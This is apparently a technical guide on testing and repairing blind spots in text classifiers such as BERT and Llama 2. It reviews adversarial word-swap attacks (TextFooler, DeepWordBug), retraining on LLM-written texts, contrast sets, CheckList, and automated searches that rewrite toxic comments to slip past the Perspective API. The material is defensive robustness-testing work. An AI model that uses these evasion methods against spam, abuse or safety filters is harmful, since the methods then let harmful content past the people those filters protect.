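| Task and classifier | Relabelled errors | LLM-written texts | Human-written texts |
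|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | 4.2 | 8.2 | 35.2 |
| MRPC, Llama 2 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 52.2 |
| IMDB, BERT | 5.8 | 24.0 | 17.7 |
| IMDB, Llama 2 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 19.8 |
| QNLI, BERT | 16.6 | 26.4 | 2.5 |
| QNLI, Llama 2 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 2.7 |

Across all twelve combinations, the new method reduced errors by an average of 23.43 percent with LLM-written texts and 21.68 percent with human-written ones. Relabelling reduced them by 8.86 percent for BERT and 7.06 percent for Llama 2. The paper's introduction gives lower averages for the new method, 22.37 percent with LLM-written texts and 15.78 percent with human-written ones, but the error counts in its results table give the higher figures above. Accuracy on unaltered texts stayed within one percentage point of the original.

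LLM-written texts did better than relabelling in all twelve combinations, and human-written ones did better in nine. The three exceptions were all on QNLI, the task that several participants had misunderstood. In one of them, BERT under TextFooler, human-written texts increased high-confidence errors by 5.46 percent, from 1,923 to 2,028.

People also produced the best single result. On MRPC, 73 human-written texts cut BERT's errors under TextFooler by 56.09 percent, from 952 to 418. The researchers suggest that rare insights can have a large effect, and mention a participant who noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference. But a sentence that now refers to the Bible may no longer mean the same as the sentence it is paired with, in which case the classifier's new answer was right.

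The 168 participants cost $1,072, while the language model produced as many hypotheses and texts for $46. At $12 an hour, that $1,072 pays for about 89 hours of work. Even one full set for the three tasks needs 2,668 texts and about as many hypotheses, which leaves roughly a minute per answer. More time might have improved the human results, but it would have cost more.

The comparison with relabelling is fair on IMDB, where the attacks produced plenty of errors to relabel. It looks less fair for Llama 2 on QNLI. The limit was 2,095 texts, but the attacks found only 879 and 952 high-confidence errors on a test set the same size as the validation set, so relabelling probably had fewer than half as many texts as the rival method.

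More importantly, the researchers did not try adding the same number of ordinary LLM-written texts, produced without any hypothesis, so some of the benefit might come from more varied training data. They also report only one figure for each combination, so it is hard to tell how much the counts would change if they trained the same classifier again with a different random seed.

### Blind spots planted on purpose

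The true blind spots in the main experiment are unknown, so Lippmann and colleagues created some in their side experiment. They used an older type of neural network with no prior training on other text. They took 600 positive and 600 negative words from published lists, then used three different methods to remove training reviews containing those words, which gave three biased versions of the network. The controls were the version trained on 2,500 random reviews and one trained on all 25,000.

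The researchers wrote the hypotheses themselves, knowing which words they had removed, and had a language model write matching reviews. The table shows high-confidence errors under TextFooler.

| Training data | Errors before | Errors after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,725 | 784 | 54.55% |
| Random 2,500 | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31.49% |
| Positively biased | 4,607 | 1,201 | 73.93% |
| Negatively biased | 4,394 | 845 | 80.77% |
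| Biased both ways | 9,231 | 2,331 | 74.75% |

Errors fell most in the three versions with planted blind spots, which supports the claim that targeted texts can repair a known gap. The best comparison is the random version, because its training set was about as small as theirs, and its errors fell by less than half as much. But errors also fell by more than half in the version trained on all the reviews, which had no planted blind spot, so something other than filling the planted gaps must explain that drop. The experiment also doesn't test whether a person or a language model can guess the cause of an unknown blind spot, since the researchers knew the causes from the start.

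Retraining barely changed TextFooler's success rate in any version. In the version biased both ways, it went from 73.94 to 74.01 percent. If the researchers used the same 12,500 test reviews as in the main experiment, the classifier got about 10,100 reviews wrong under attack both before and after retraining. But the share of those errors above the confidence threshold fell from about 92 to 23 percent.

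### Fewer errors or lower confidence

In the main results too, the count of high-confidence errors can fall because the classifier makes fewer errors or because it makes them with less confidence. Multiplying the 12,500 IMDB test reviews by BERT's error rate under attack gives the total number of errors, which helps distinguish the two explanations.

| Attack | Added texts | All errors under attack | High-confidence errors | Share |
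|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | None | 11,230 | 1,882 | 16.8% |
| TextFooler | Relabelled errors | 11,220 | 1,732 | 15.4% |
| TextFooler | LLM-written | 11,200 | 1,241 | 11.1% |
| TextFooler | Human-written | 10,100 | 1,518 | 15.0% |
| DeepWordBug | None | 11,310 | 1,682 | 14.9% |
| DeepWordBug | Relabelled errors | 10,940 | 1,621 | 14.8% |
| DeepWordBug | LLM-written | 9,820 | 1,448 | 14.7% |
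| DeepWordBug | Human-written | 10,590 | 1,412 | 13.3% |

After retraining with LLM-written texts, BERT made 641 fewer high-confidence errors under TextFooler but only about 30 fewer errors overall. Nearly all of the improvement came from errors whose confidence fell below 0.65. The reported attack success rate rose from 88.46 to 93.18 percent, although the accuracies imply that it stayed at about 89 percent. By either figure, BERT was no less likely than before to give a wrong answer under attack.

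The retrained classifier was harder to fool in one respect: TextFooler had to change 7.62 percent of the words, up from 4.59 percent, or about 18 words per review, up from 11. More edits are more likely to change a review's true label, so the 1,241 remaining errors may include more false alarms than the original 1,882.

The pattern differs elsewhere in the table. Under DeepWordBug, the LLM-written texts reduced total errors by about 1,500, but the share of errors made with high confidence hardly changed. Under TextFooler, human-written texts also reduced total errors, even though they left more high-confidence errors than the LLM-written texts did. The record result on MRPC, however, looks like the first case, since BERT's total errors fell only from about 1,560 to 1,500 while its high-confidence errors fell from 952 to 418.

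Lower confidence is an improvement if it is limited to the classifier's mistakes, because more of them then go to a human reviewer. If confidence falls on everything, reviewers also receive many correct predictions, and the classifier is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Lippmann and colleagues plot confidence before and after retraining and conclude that calibration improved, but their plots cover only the texts that the classifier got wrong, so confidence on correct answers might have fallen just as much.

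A drop in high-confidence errors can be misleading. *Blind Spot Illumination in LLMs through Data Valuation and Synthetic Sample Generation* (Chen, 2024), a master's thesis that Lippmann co-supervised, tests, among other methods, one that gives some training examples more weight than others. On MRPC, this method reduced high-confidence errors from 387 to 337, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 81.0 to 69.9 percent and average confidence from 83.3 to 75.4 percent. Chen attributes the smaller error count to the lower confidence and recommends reporting average confidence beside it.

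The thesis also repeats the method of Lippmann and colleagues, using DeepWordBug and an older OpenAI model as the writer, but reports much weaker results. High-confidence errors fell by 0.5 percent on IMDB, from 10,024 to 9,978, and by 4 percent on MRPC, from 387 to 371. In the later paper, they fell by 13.9 and 5.8 percent for BERT. The repeat is not an exact replication, because the classifiers in the thesis were trained for two passes through the data instead of ten, and the MRPC classifier was a smaller version of BERT. The results still suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the set-up.

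As a control, the tester can use the temperature rescaling described earlier to calibrate the original and retrained classifiers on the same labelled, unaltered texts, then count high-confidence errors again. If the retrained classifier still makes fewer of them, that is better evidence that it makes fewer errors or has become less confident specifically where it is wrong. The tester can tell which by comparing the total number of errors each classifier makes under attack.

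Firms that send low-confidence predictions to reviewers could also adjust the confidence threshold after retraining. If 95 percent of ordinary texts scored above the old threshold, the tester picks a new one that 95 percent still score above. The reviewers' workload then stays the same, and any remaining drop in high-confidence errors benefits the firm.

Counting errors at several confidence thresholds is useful here too. One combination of methods in Chen's thesis reduced IMDB errors above 0.65 confidence by only 1.2 percent but cut those above 0.9 by 20.3 percent, from 3,503 to 2,792. Average confidence also fell by about three points, so rescaling the confidence scores might remove some of that gain.

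### What altered texts do in training

A developer could skip the explanations and train directly on the altered texts. Morris and colleagues tested this with one-sentence film reviews. TextFooler with its ordinary settings produced 7,382 successful altered texts from 9,595 training sentences, and their stricter version produced 825. They added each set to the original training data, trained BERT for ten passes, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

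Retraining on the 7,382 loosely constrained texts lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while retraining on the 825 strictly constrained ones raised it slightly. When the researchers attacked the retrained classifiers with both versions of TextFooler, they found no significant change in robustness from either set. The smaller set had better texts but was only a ninth of the size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of text quality from the effect of set size.

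This contradicts Jin and colleagues, who reported that training on TextFooler's output made classifiers more robust. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between random seeds, and even between successive passes of the same training run. They suggest Jin and colleagues may have trained one classifier on each dataset and happened to see an improvement. The same caution applies to the single figures in Lippmann and colleagues' results.

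Training on altered texts can help more against the attack that produced them than against other attacks. Raina and colleagues added DeepWordBug's misspelled texts to the training data of a film-review classifier. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1 to 37.4 percent, but its accuracy under a different attack, TextFooler, rose only from 17.8 to 22.4 percent. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by almost two percentage points. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that, in models that rank or score texts, robustness often transferred poorly between attacks that inject content and attacks that do not. If the developer trains on errors from one attack, the final test should include another.

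Raina and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no altered texts. They divided the logits by 200 during training, which brings the predicted probabilities closer together, so the model has to push the classes further apart to compensate. After calibration, accuracy rose from 18.8 to 26.8 percent under TextFooler and from 21.1 to 35.2 percent under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by one point. The method is worth trying alongside any targeted data if a developer can change the training procedure, because it has little downside.

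### Becoming too stubborn

A classifier that learns to ignore small changes in wording may also ignore changes that matter. Chen and colleagues, who named obstinate examples in 2022, measured this on sentence-pair tasks. They trained with SAFER, which randomly swaps words for synonyms while keeping the label, and then ran two attacks. The synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes when it should not, and the antonym attack succeeds if the prediction stays the same after one word is replaced with its opposite.

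The table gives success rates against BERT in percent. A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training, and BAT is Chen and colleagues' own remedy. MNLI is an inference task, and QQP is the task of identifying duplicate Quora questions.

| Task | Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Normal | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| MNLI | A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| MNLI | SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 |
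| MNLI | BAT | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| QQP | Normal | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| QQP | A2T | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| QQP | SAFER | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| QQP | BAT | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| MRPC | Normal | 8.2 | 67.8 |
| MRPC | SAFER | 3.2 | 77.2 |
| MRPC | BAT | 6.6 | 45.2 |

SAFER made BERT much more resistant to synonym swaps but more vulnerable to antonyms on all three tasks. On MNLI, the antonym rate rose more for RoBERTa than for BERT, from 55.9 to 67.2 percent. A2T did not make BERT more vulnerable to antonyms, and on QQP it reduced both the synonym and antonym rates. For RoBERTa, it raised the antonym rate by only one or two points. The trade-off therefore depends on the training method, and it seems to be severe with SAFER's heavy use of label-preserving swaps. The antonym rates probably include some edits that left the true label unchanged, although Chen and colleagues chose tasks where they expected it to change.

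BAT, short for Balanced Adversarial Training, shows the model both kinds of edit. The version in the table adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

max(0, d(x, xₛ) + m − d(x, xₐ))

Here x is the original text, xₛ is a version with synonyms, xₐ is a version with an antonym, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The term is zero when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version is, by at least m. BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than one point, but the method protects less against synonyms than SAFER does.

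Using BAT requires being able to train the model and read its internal representations. Other developers can take the simpler option of adding edits that change the label, with their new labels, to the training data along with the edits that keep it. The "boundary" variants described earlier serve the same purpose. In the running example, the training data would include both a review that calls the editing "thoughtful" and one that calls it "thoughtless".

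Lippmann and colleagues did not test their retrained classifiers for obstinate errors, which their definition does not count. This omission matters most for MRPC, where their method achieved its largest reductions and where SAFER raised the antonym attack's success rate by more than nine points. Running an antonym attack before and after retraining would show whether the classifier had improved at the task or only become less responsive to changes in wording.

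### Targeted training data in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly kept the idea of writing data to target one model's weaknesses, and has automated more of the process. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) defines a targeted generator as a function that takes a labelled dataset and the model trained on it, and returns new data that improve the model's average performance. A generator can meet that definition without fixing a small blind spot, so a developer concerned with high-confidence errors still has to count them separately.

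Song and colleagues give some evidence on whether the explanations themselves help. They used PaDA-Agent to train Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on question answering, reasoning, maths and coding. A larger Llama model wrote half as many new examples as the training set contained, and a Claude model scored them for quality. The validation errors guided the writing but never entered the training data.

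With 1,000 original training examples, accuracy rose by between two and just over three points on three tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it rose from 24.2 percent, about what guessing among four answers would give, to 51.2 percent. Most of that gain did not require targeting patterns of failure, since AugGPT, a method that has a language model rephrase the training examples without looking for such patterns, reached 45.2 percent.

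The researchers also tried removing the step that finds patterns in the validation errors, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 points on a set of science questions. With 500 test questions per task, the 3.8-point drop could be partly chance, and the 0.3-point drop is too small to show an effect. These results modestly support explaining errors before writing data, but they come from tasks other than text classification.

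The writer has to choose which errors to start from. *AutoGeTS* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice for text classifiers by searching for the input examples whose LLM-written variants improve the classifier most. But a poor selection rule can be worse than choosing at random. In the Delft thesis, texts based on errors selected from training examples with high estimated value left more errors above 0.65, on both IMDB and MRPC, than texts based on randomly chosen errors. Random selection is a reasonable default until a developer has evidence for something better.

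The labels of the new texts need to be checked as carefully as those of altered ones. *PromptAug* (2025) examined LLM-written training texts about human conflict and found four recurring sources of wrong labels: fluid language, ambiguous humour, ambiguous generated content, and misinterpreted generated content. For image classifiers, *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to discard generated pictures that do not match the intended description.

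*TARDiS* (2025) rewrites doubtful texts instead of discarding them. It shows a language model the new text with similar labelled examples and asks which class the text belongs to. If the answer differs from the intended class, the model edits the text to fit that class. This saves material, but the texts that are hard for the model to classify may be the unusual ones that the classifier most needs to learn from, and editing could make their wording ordinary. A person should compare a sample of the texts before and after editing, and restore any that already fit the intended class.

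## Whether the errors found matter in ordinary use

A blind spot causes errors in ordinary use only if real users write texts that fall into it. Let w be the share of users' texts that have the feature in question, and e the share of those texts that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. The blind spot then causes confident errors on a share

w × e

of all texts. If one message in 2,000 contains "dejected" and the classifier gets 40 percent of those confidently wrong, that is one confident error in every 5,000 messages. A service with a million messages a day would have 200 such errors daily, and a firm with 5,000 messages a year would have about one a year. A perturbation search measures neither w nor e. The substitution test in the previous section gives a rough idea of e, but w can only come from real text.

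### The case that altered texts are too strange to matter

Zhao, Dua and Singh raised an early objection in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017). They accepted that altered inputs expose "blind spots", but argued that a deployed classifier is unlikely to face them. Their method looks for errors among natural sentences. It converts a sentence into a vector, tries nearby vectors, and uses a model trained on real sentences to turn each one back into text. In one example, the classifier had to compare a statement with the premise that a man in jean shorts is grilling. When the method changed "The man is walking his dog" to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. Against another classifier, the same sentence became "A man is winning a race", which is natural English but has little to do with the original. Searching for natural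 sentences can therefore lose the close comparison that makes a pair informative.

Readers often notice word swaps. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants judged 60.3 percent of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.4 percent of the unaltered ones. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5 percent for FGA to 68.5 percent for PSO, and it rose with the number of changed words. The questionnaire began by explaining what computer-altered text is, so participants were on the alert. They suspected 86.8 percent of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 25.5 percent of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for unaltered texts. A tester can therefore ask annotators about clarity during the label check and set the unclear texts aside.

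*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* reports smaller differences. Readers rated the naturalness of film reviews from 1 to 5. Among altered reviews that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, TextFooler's scored 0.67 points below the originals and PSO's only 0.17 below. Reviews edited by people scored 0.50 below, so human edits can also make wording less natural. PSO may have done so much better here because these were full-length reviews, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of up to 50 words.

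Hauser and colleagues argue that the attacks succeed mainly by giving the model poor data. They counted how often words occurred in the classifier's training set. On AG News, a dataset of news items, the words that TextFooler removed occurred a median of 736 times, and their replacements occurred a median of 18 times. On Yelp reviews, the medians were 4,240 and 19.

They then tested whether a classifier would resist the attacks if it had seen similar words. Their defence has two steps:

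1. **Training on substitutions.** For each batch of training texts, the program finds the words that matter most to the prediction, up to 40 percent of the total. It replaces them with words that have a similarity above 0.5 in TextFooler's embedding, favouring the less similar ones. The classifier trains on both versions.
2. **Averaging over substitutions.** When a text arrives, the program makes eight versions of it, each with 40 percent of the words (other than stop words) randomly replaced in the same way. It adds up the classifier's raw scores for the eight versions and picks the class with the highest total.

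The table gives the results for BERT in percent.

| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy on ordinary texts | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.6 | 85.0 |
| AG News | Training only | 94.8 | 52.4 |
| AG News | Averaging only | 87.9 | 10.3 |
| AG News | Both | 93.8 | 3.9 |
| Yelp | None | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| Yelp | Training only | 97.1 | 29.8 |
| Yelp | Averaging only | 94.5 | 6.1 |
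| Yelp | Both | 96.6 | 4.4 |

With both steps, success rates also fell below 5 percent for the other attacks, except for a version of TextFooler without its sentence filter, which succeeded on 5.04 percent of Yelp reviews.

The figures for averaging are probably too favourable, because TextFooler searched for errors in the classifier without averaging, and Hauser and colleagues applied averaging only to the finished texts. An attacker who could query the whole system would search for texts that it still misclassifies after averaging. Hauser and colleagues expect this to still be hard, but they did not test it.

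It is also unclear whether the result makes the original errors unimportant. If training on similar words removes many of the errors, the classifier had learned too little about those words, which is how a blind spot arises, as in the white-dog example. The averaging result is better evidence for the objection. When random swaps elsewhere in a text restore the right answer, the error depended on one exact combination of words, which a real user is unlikely to write. A tester could therefore give priority to errors that survive a few random synonym swaps.

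### Why some of these errors will still occur

AG News has 120,000 training items, so a word with 18 occurrences appears in about one item in 6,700. Texts with at least one unfamiliar word are much more common, because there are many such words. Rarity also does not explain every attack. The words that BERT-Attack inserted had a median of 344 occurrences on AG News, compared with 585 for the words they replaced.

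Typing mistakes are common, and even random ones can change a classifier's predictions. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, randomly swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines. They counted a failure if the predicted sentiment changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Microsoft's sentiment service failed on 5.6 percent of the tweets, Google's on 10.2 percent and Amazon's on 10.4 percent. These results are from 2019, and the services have probably changed since.

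In a more recent experiment, however, a fixed set of alterations barely changed the confidence of a text-message spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT (*Evasion Attacks*, 2026). The paper gives results for individual messages rather than an average over many, so it does not establish that the filter is robust. The results do suggest that fixed edits can miss weaknesses that a search guided by the classifier's scores might find.

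For spam filters and abuse filters, deliberate evasion is part of ordinary use. The formula w × e still applies, but the evader controls w. Once a spammer discovers that an odd synonym gets a message through, that synonym will stop being rare. The altered text still has to work on its human target, and Dyrmishi and colleagues note that awkward grammar in a phishing email may put its victim off. They conclude that the right standard depends on the use case, so a tester should judge naturalness strictly for phishing and more loosely for insults, which can hurt even when badly written.

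An unnatural text can also be easy to understand. The film review whose writer was "incensed" is odd English but clearly negative, and someone writing in a second language could easily produce it. A classifier that confidently labels it "positive" is wrong, whether the text came from a person or a perturbation.

### Tests on edits that people made

To settle the dispute directly, researchers could find a classifier's blind spots by perturbation and then look for the same errors in the texts it receives in deployment. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest is *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), which used changes that Wikipedia's editors had made for their own reasons.

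They studied reading comprehension, in which a model answers questions about a passage. For each test passage from Wikipedia, they searched the article's history for a later version of the same paragraph. They kept the pair if the correct answer to at least one question still appeared in the later version. They then compared the models' scores on the original and later versions.

On average, the Wikipedia edits had little effect. Sixteen BERT-type models lost at most 1.5 percent of their score on either of two standard datasets, and at most 3.06 percent on answerable questions alone. Some edits even turned wrong answers into right ones. TextFooler was far more damaging, with success rates of 85.0 and 90.5 percent against Hauser and colleagues' undefended classifiers. The difference is probably because Wikipedia's editors were not trying to cause errors.

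Still, some of the failures were real. Wu and colleagues had two people check 210 cases in which an edit had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, with a third to settle disagreements, and a person could still find the right answer in 86 percent of them. Ordinary copy-editing was involved in more than 40 percent of the failures. Where the question had an answer, the sentence containing it was unchanged in 34.5 percent of the failures, compared with 71.5 percent of the cases in which every model stayed correct. Where an edit falls therefore seems to matter more than its size, which had almost no correlation with failure.

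These failures also carried over to newer models. On a set of questions chosen because BERT-type models failed on them, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.2 to 85.9 percent. Choosing the questions this way inflates the drop, although the selection did not depend on GPT-4o's answers.

The retraining results give some support to perturbation searches. Wu and colleagues found that training models on texts with artificial changes to words or letters improved the models' performance on the natural edits, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. An earlier study of machine translation by Belinkov and Bisk found no such improvement, so the benefit may depend on the task.

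None of this measures high-confidence errors or classification. For classification, Wu and colleagues cite Le and colleagues (2022), who collected altered spellings from human-written texts and found that these spellings made toxic-comment detection worse. That supports testing misspellings on an abuse filter, but it is weaker support for testing unusual synonyms in other tasks.

### Why the count is not an error rate

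Suppose a search of 1,000 seeds ends with 97 confirmed high-confidence errors. The search tried many versions of each seed and kept the worst, rather than sampling at random from what users write, so 9.7 percent is not an estimate of how often the classifier is confidently wrong in ordinary use.

A different search could find more errors, so the count is not an upper limit either. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples* shows how much the method matters by comparing five attacks on the same classifier, using the same 170 film reviews. The last column gives the average number of queries for a successful text that kept its sentiment.

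| Method | Reviews flipped (%) | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| People editing by hand | 48.8 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 515 |
| PSO | 100.0 | 140,956 |

A tester who used only the genetic algorithm would have found no error for 105 of the 170 reviews, whereas TextFooler flipped the classifier's prediction on 169. A limit of 300 queries per review would have stopped many of TextFooler's searches early and lowered its count without any change to the classifier.

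The effect of a confidence threshold also depends on the type of perturbation. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, models with ordinary training were least sure of their answers when the text contained misspellings. Counting only confident errors may therefore make such a model look better on misspellings than counting all errors would.

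The search covers only the topics of its seeds, and running more queries does not change this. Each edit changes a few words but not the topic, so altering 1,000 reviews of electronics will not produce a complaint about food poisoning. If users start writing about a topic that no seed covers, the results will not show how the classifier will respond.

A count of the errors found is most useful for comparing two classifiers under the same seeds, method, budget and threshold. A low count on its own is weak evidence of safety. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) explains that such tests have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model is wrong near a given text but not that it is right there, because nobody can label every possible variation.

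### Searches that cover other ground

Ribeiro and colleagues developed CheckList, a method and free software tool for testing language models the way engineers test other programs. The tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or changes over time, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple new sentences with known labels. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one city with another. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests need no labelled examples because they only compare predictions before and after the change.

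Swapping place names changed Google's prediction on 20.8 percent of tweets, Amazon's on 14.8 percent and Microsoft's on 7 percent. All three services also failed on at least 90 percent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

CheckList can cover topics that are not in any seed, because the tester writes templates and fills in the blanks. It depends on the tester's imagination, but even experienced teams seem to benefit. In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's service thought of about 30 tests and ran about 20. They found many previously unknown bugs in a product that they and their customers had already tested extensively.

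A high failure rate on a template does not mean a high error rate in use. BERT failed on 84.8 percent of the template sentences in which a negation at the end reverses a negative opinion, but it correctly classified 91.5 percent of the real film-review sentences that contained some form of negation. Ribeiro and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that ordinary test sets hide weaknesses. The difference also suggests that this kind of negation is uncommon in those reviews, so w is small even though e is large.

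**Contrast sets.** Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts make small edits that usually do change the true label, and they call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite. In one of their examples, a negative film review says that the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience". The edited review says that it "creates a deep connection", and its new label is positive. A model is consistent on a contrast set C(x), the group of edited texts around a seed x, only if it predicts the right label y′ for every text x′ in the group:

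f(x′) = y′ for all (x′, y′) in C(x).

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. Model performance on them was up to 25 percent lower than on the original test sets. For many of the datasets, producing around 1,000 texts took about a person-week.

The experts did not look at any model's predictions while editing, to avoid favouring one model's quirks. That makes sense for a public benchmark, but a team testing a single classifier wants to find its quirks. For such a team, the main benefit of contrast sets is that they reveal obstinate errors, which perturbation searches miss. But contrast sets stay close to existing texts, so they do not cover topics missing from those texts.

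In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024), Lal, Lahoti and colleagues tried to find new types of failure in the Perspective API without a person choosing the types. Their data had five types of toxic comment (identity attacks, insults, threats, obscenity and sexually explicit remarks). For each test, they held out one type and took 25 toxic comments of other types as seeds. Google's PaLM 2 proposed a kind of toxicity, such as misogyny, and then rewrote a seed to include it in a way that would be harder to detect. To be useful, a rewrite had to fool Perspective and belong to the held-out type.

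The methods rarely met both conditions. The two-step method did so for at most 5 percent of its texts, and no method in the main comparison reached 6 percent for any type. Replacing words with dictionary synonyms never met both conditions on four of the five types, which illustrates how close word swaps stay to their seeds.

Even 5 percent may be too high. PaLM 2 also classified the type of each new comment, with an accuracy of 76 to 86 percent. It assigned the held-out type to 10 to 34 percent of the comments made by swapping synonyms. Many of those classifications were probably wrong, because a synonym should rarely turn an insult into a threat.

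The new comments also need new toxicity labels, because a rewrite this free may not have the same label as its seed. In one example from Lal and colleagues, the original comment begins with a swear word and demands that someone "lock up Maryland", and the rewrite replaces the swearing with "This is insane". If Perspective called the rewrite harmless, many readers would agree. Automated discovery is a good source of ideas for an abuse filter, but a team with few annotators may not be able to label the comments it produces.

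### A worked decision

In this invented example, an online shop is about to deploy a classifier that flags customer messages about dangerous products. The classifier runs on the shop's own computer and returns scores, and the software acts without human review when the classifier's confidence is 0.9 or higher. The team has 1,000 labelled messages, drawn at random and kept out of training, and 20,000 older unlabelled messages. It has time for 600 more labels, which would take about five hours at 30 seconds each. Under the labelling procedure described earlier, each text needs about 2.2 labels.

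| Use of the budget | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions that contradict a recorded label | 12 | 26 |
| Label-changing edits, each checked by a second person | 50 | 50 |
| Apparent high-confidence errors from the perturbation search | 120 | 264 |
| Unaltered controls mixed in with them | 30 | 66 |
| Real messages with a suspected feature | 85 | 187 |
| Total | 297 | 593 |

The team first runs the classifier on 1,000 real texts. It makes 800 of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 12 of those contradict the recorded label. Annotators find that eight of the 12 are classifier errors and the other four are labeling errors. The error rate among these confident predictions is therefore about 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2 percent. The team should report this rate for ordinary use and not replace it with results from the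 later steps.

Next, the team writes two sets of quick tests. The first set contains invariance tests, which change cities, customer names and order numbers and need no labels. For the second, one person spends two hours writing 50 edits that change the true label, such as turning "the charger burned my hand" into "the charger has never burned my hand". A second person labels these edits without seeing the intended answers.

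The team then runs TextFooler and DeepWordBug on the messages that the classifier gets right, and continues each search until the score for the wrong class reaches 0.9. This yields 120 apparent errors, at most one per original message, and annotators confirm 85 of them. The classifier seems to miss danger when a customer writes "singed" instead of "burned" or misspells "smoke", and substitution tests support both patterns.

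The team uses the last 187 labels on real messages. It searches the 20,000 older messages and finds 60 with "singed" and 25 with a misspelling of "smoke". The classifier is confidently wrong on 18 of the 60 and on none of the 25. The first blind spot therefore causes an error in about one message in 1,100, which is worth repairing when a missed report could mean an injury. For the second, e could still be as high as 11 percent, but that would mean an error in only about one message in 7,000, so the team can leave it for later. If neither feature had appeared in the older messages, the team would have done better to use the labels on a guided search through that pool, like the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

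For a spam filter, however, the team should repair both weaknesses, because a spammer who learned about the second could misspell the word in every message. A team without any older messages cannot estimate w before launch. For the first few weeks, it can have the software send every message with a suspected feature to a person, whatever the classifier's confidence, and decide from those messages what to repair.
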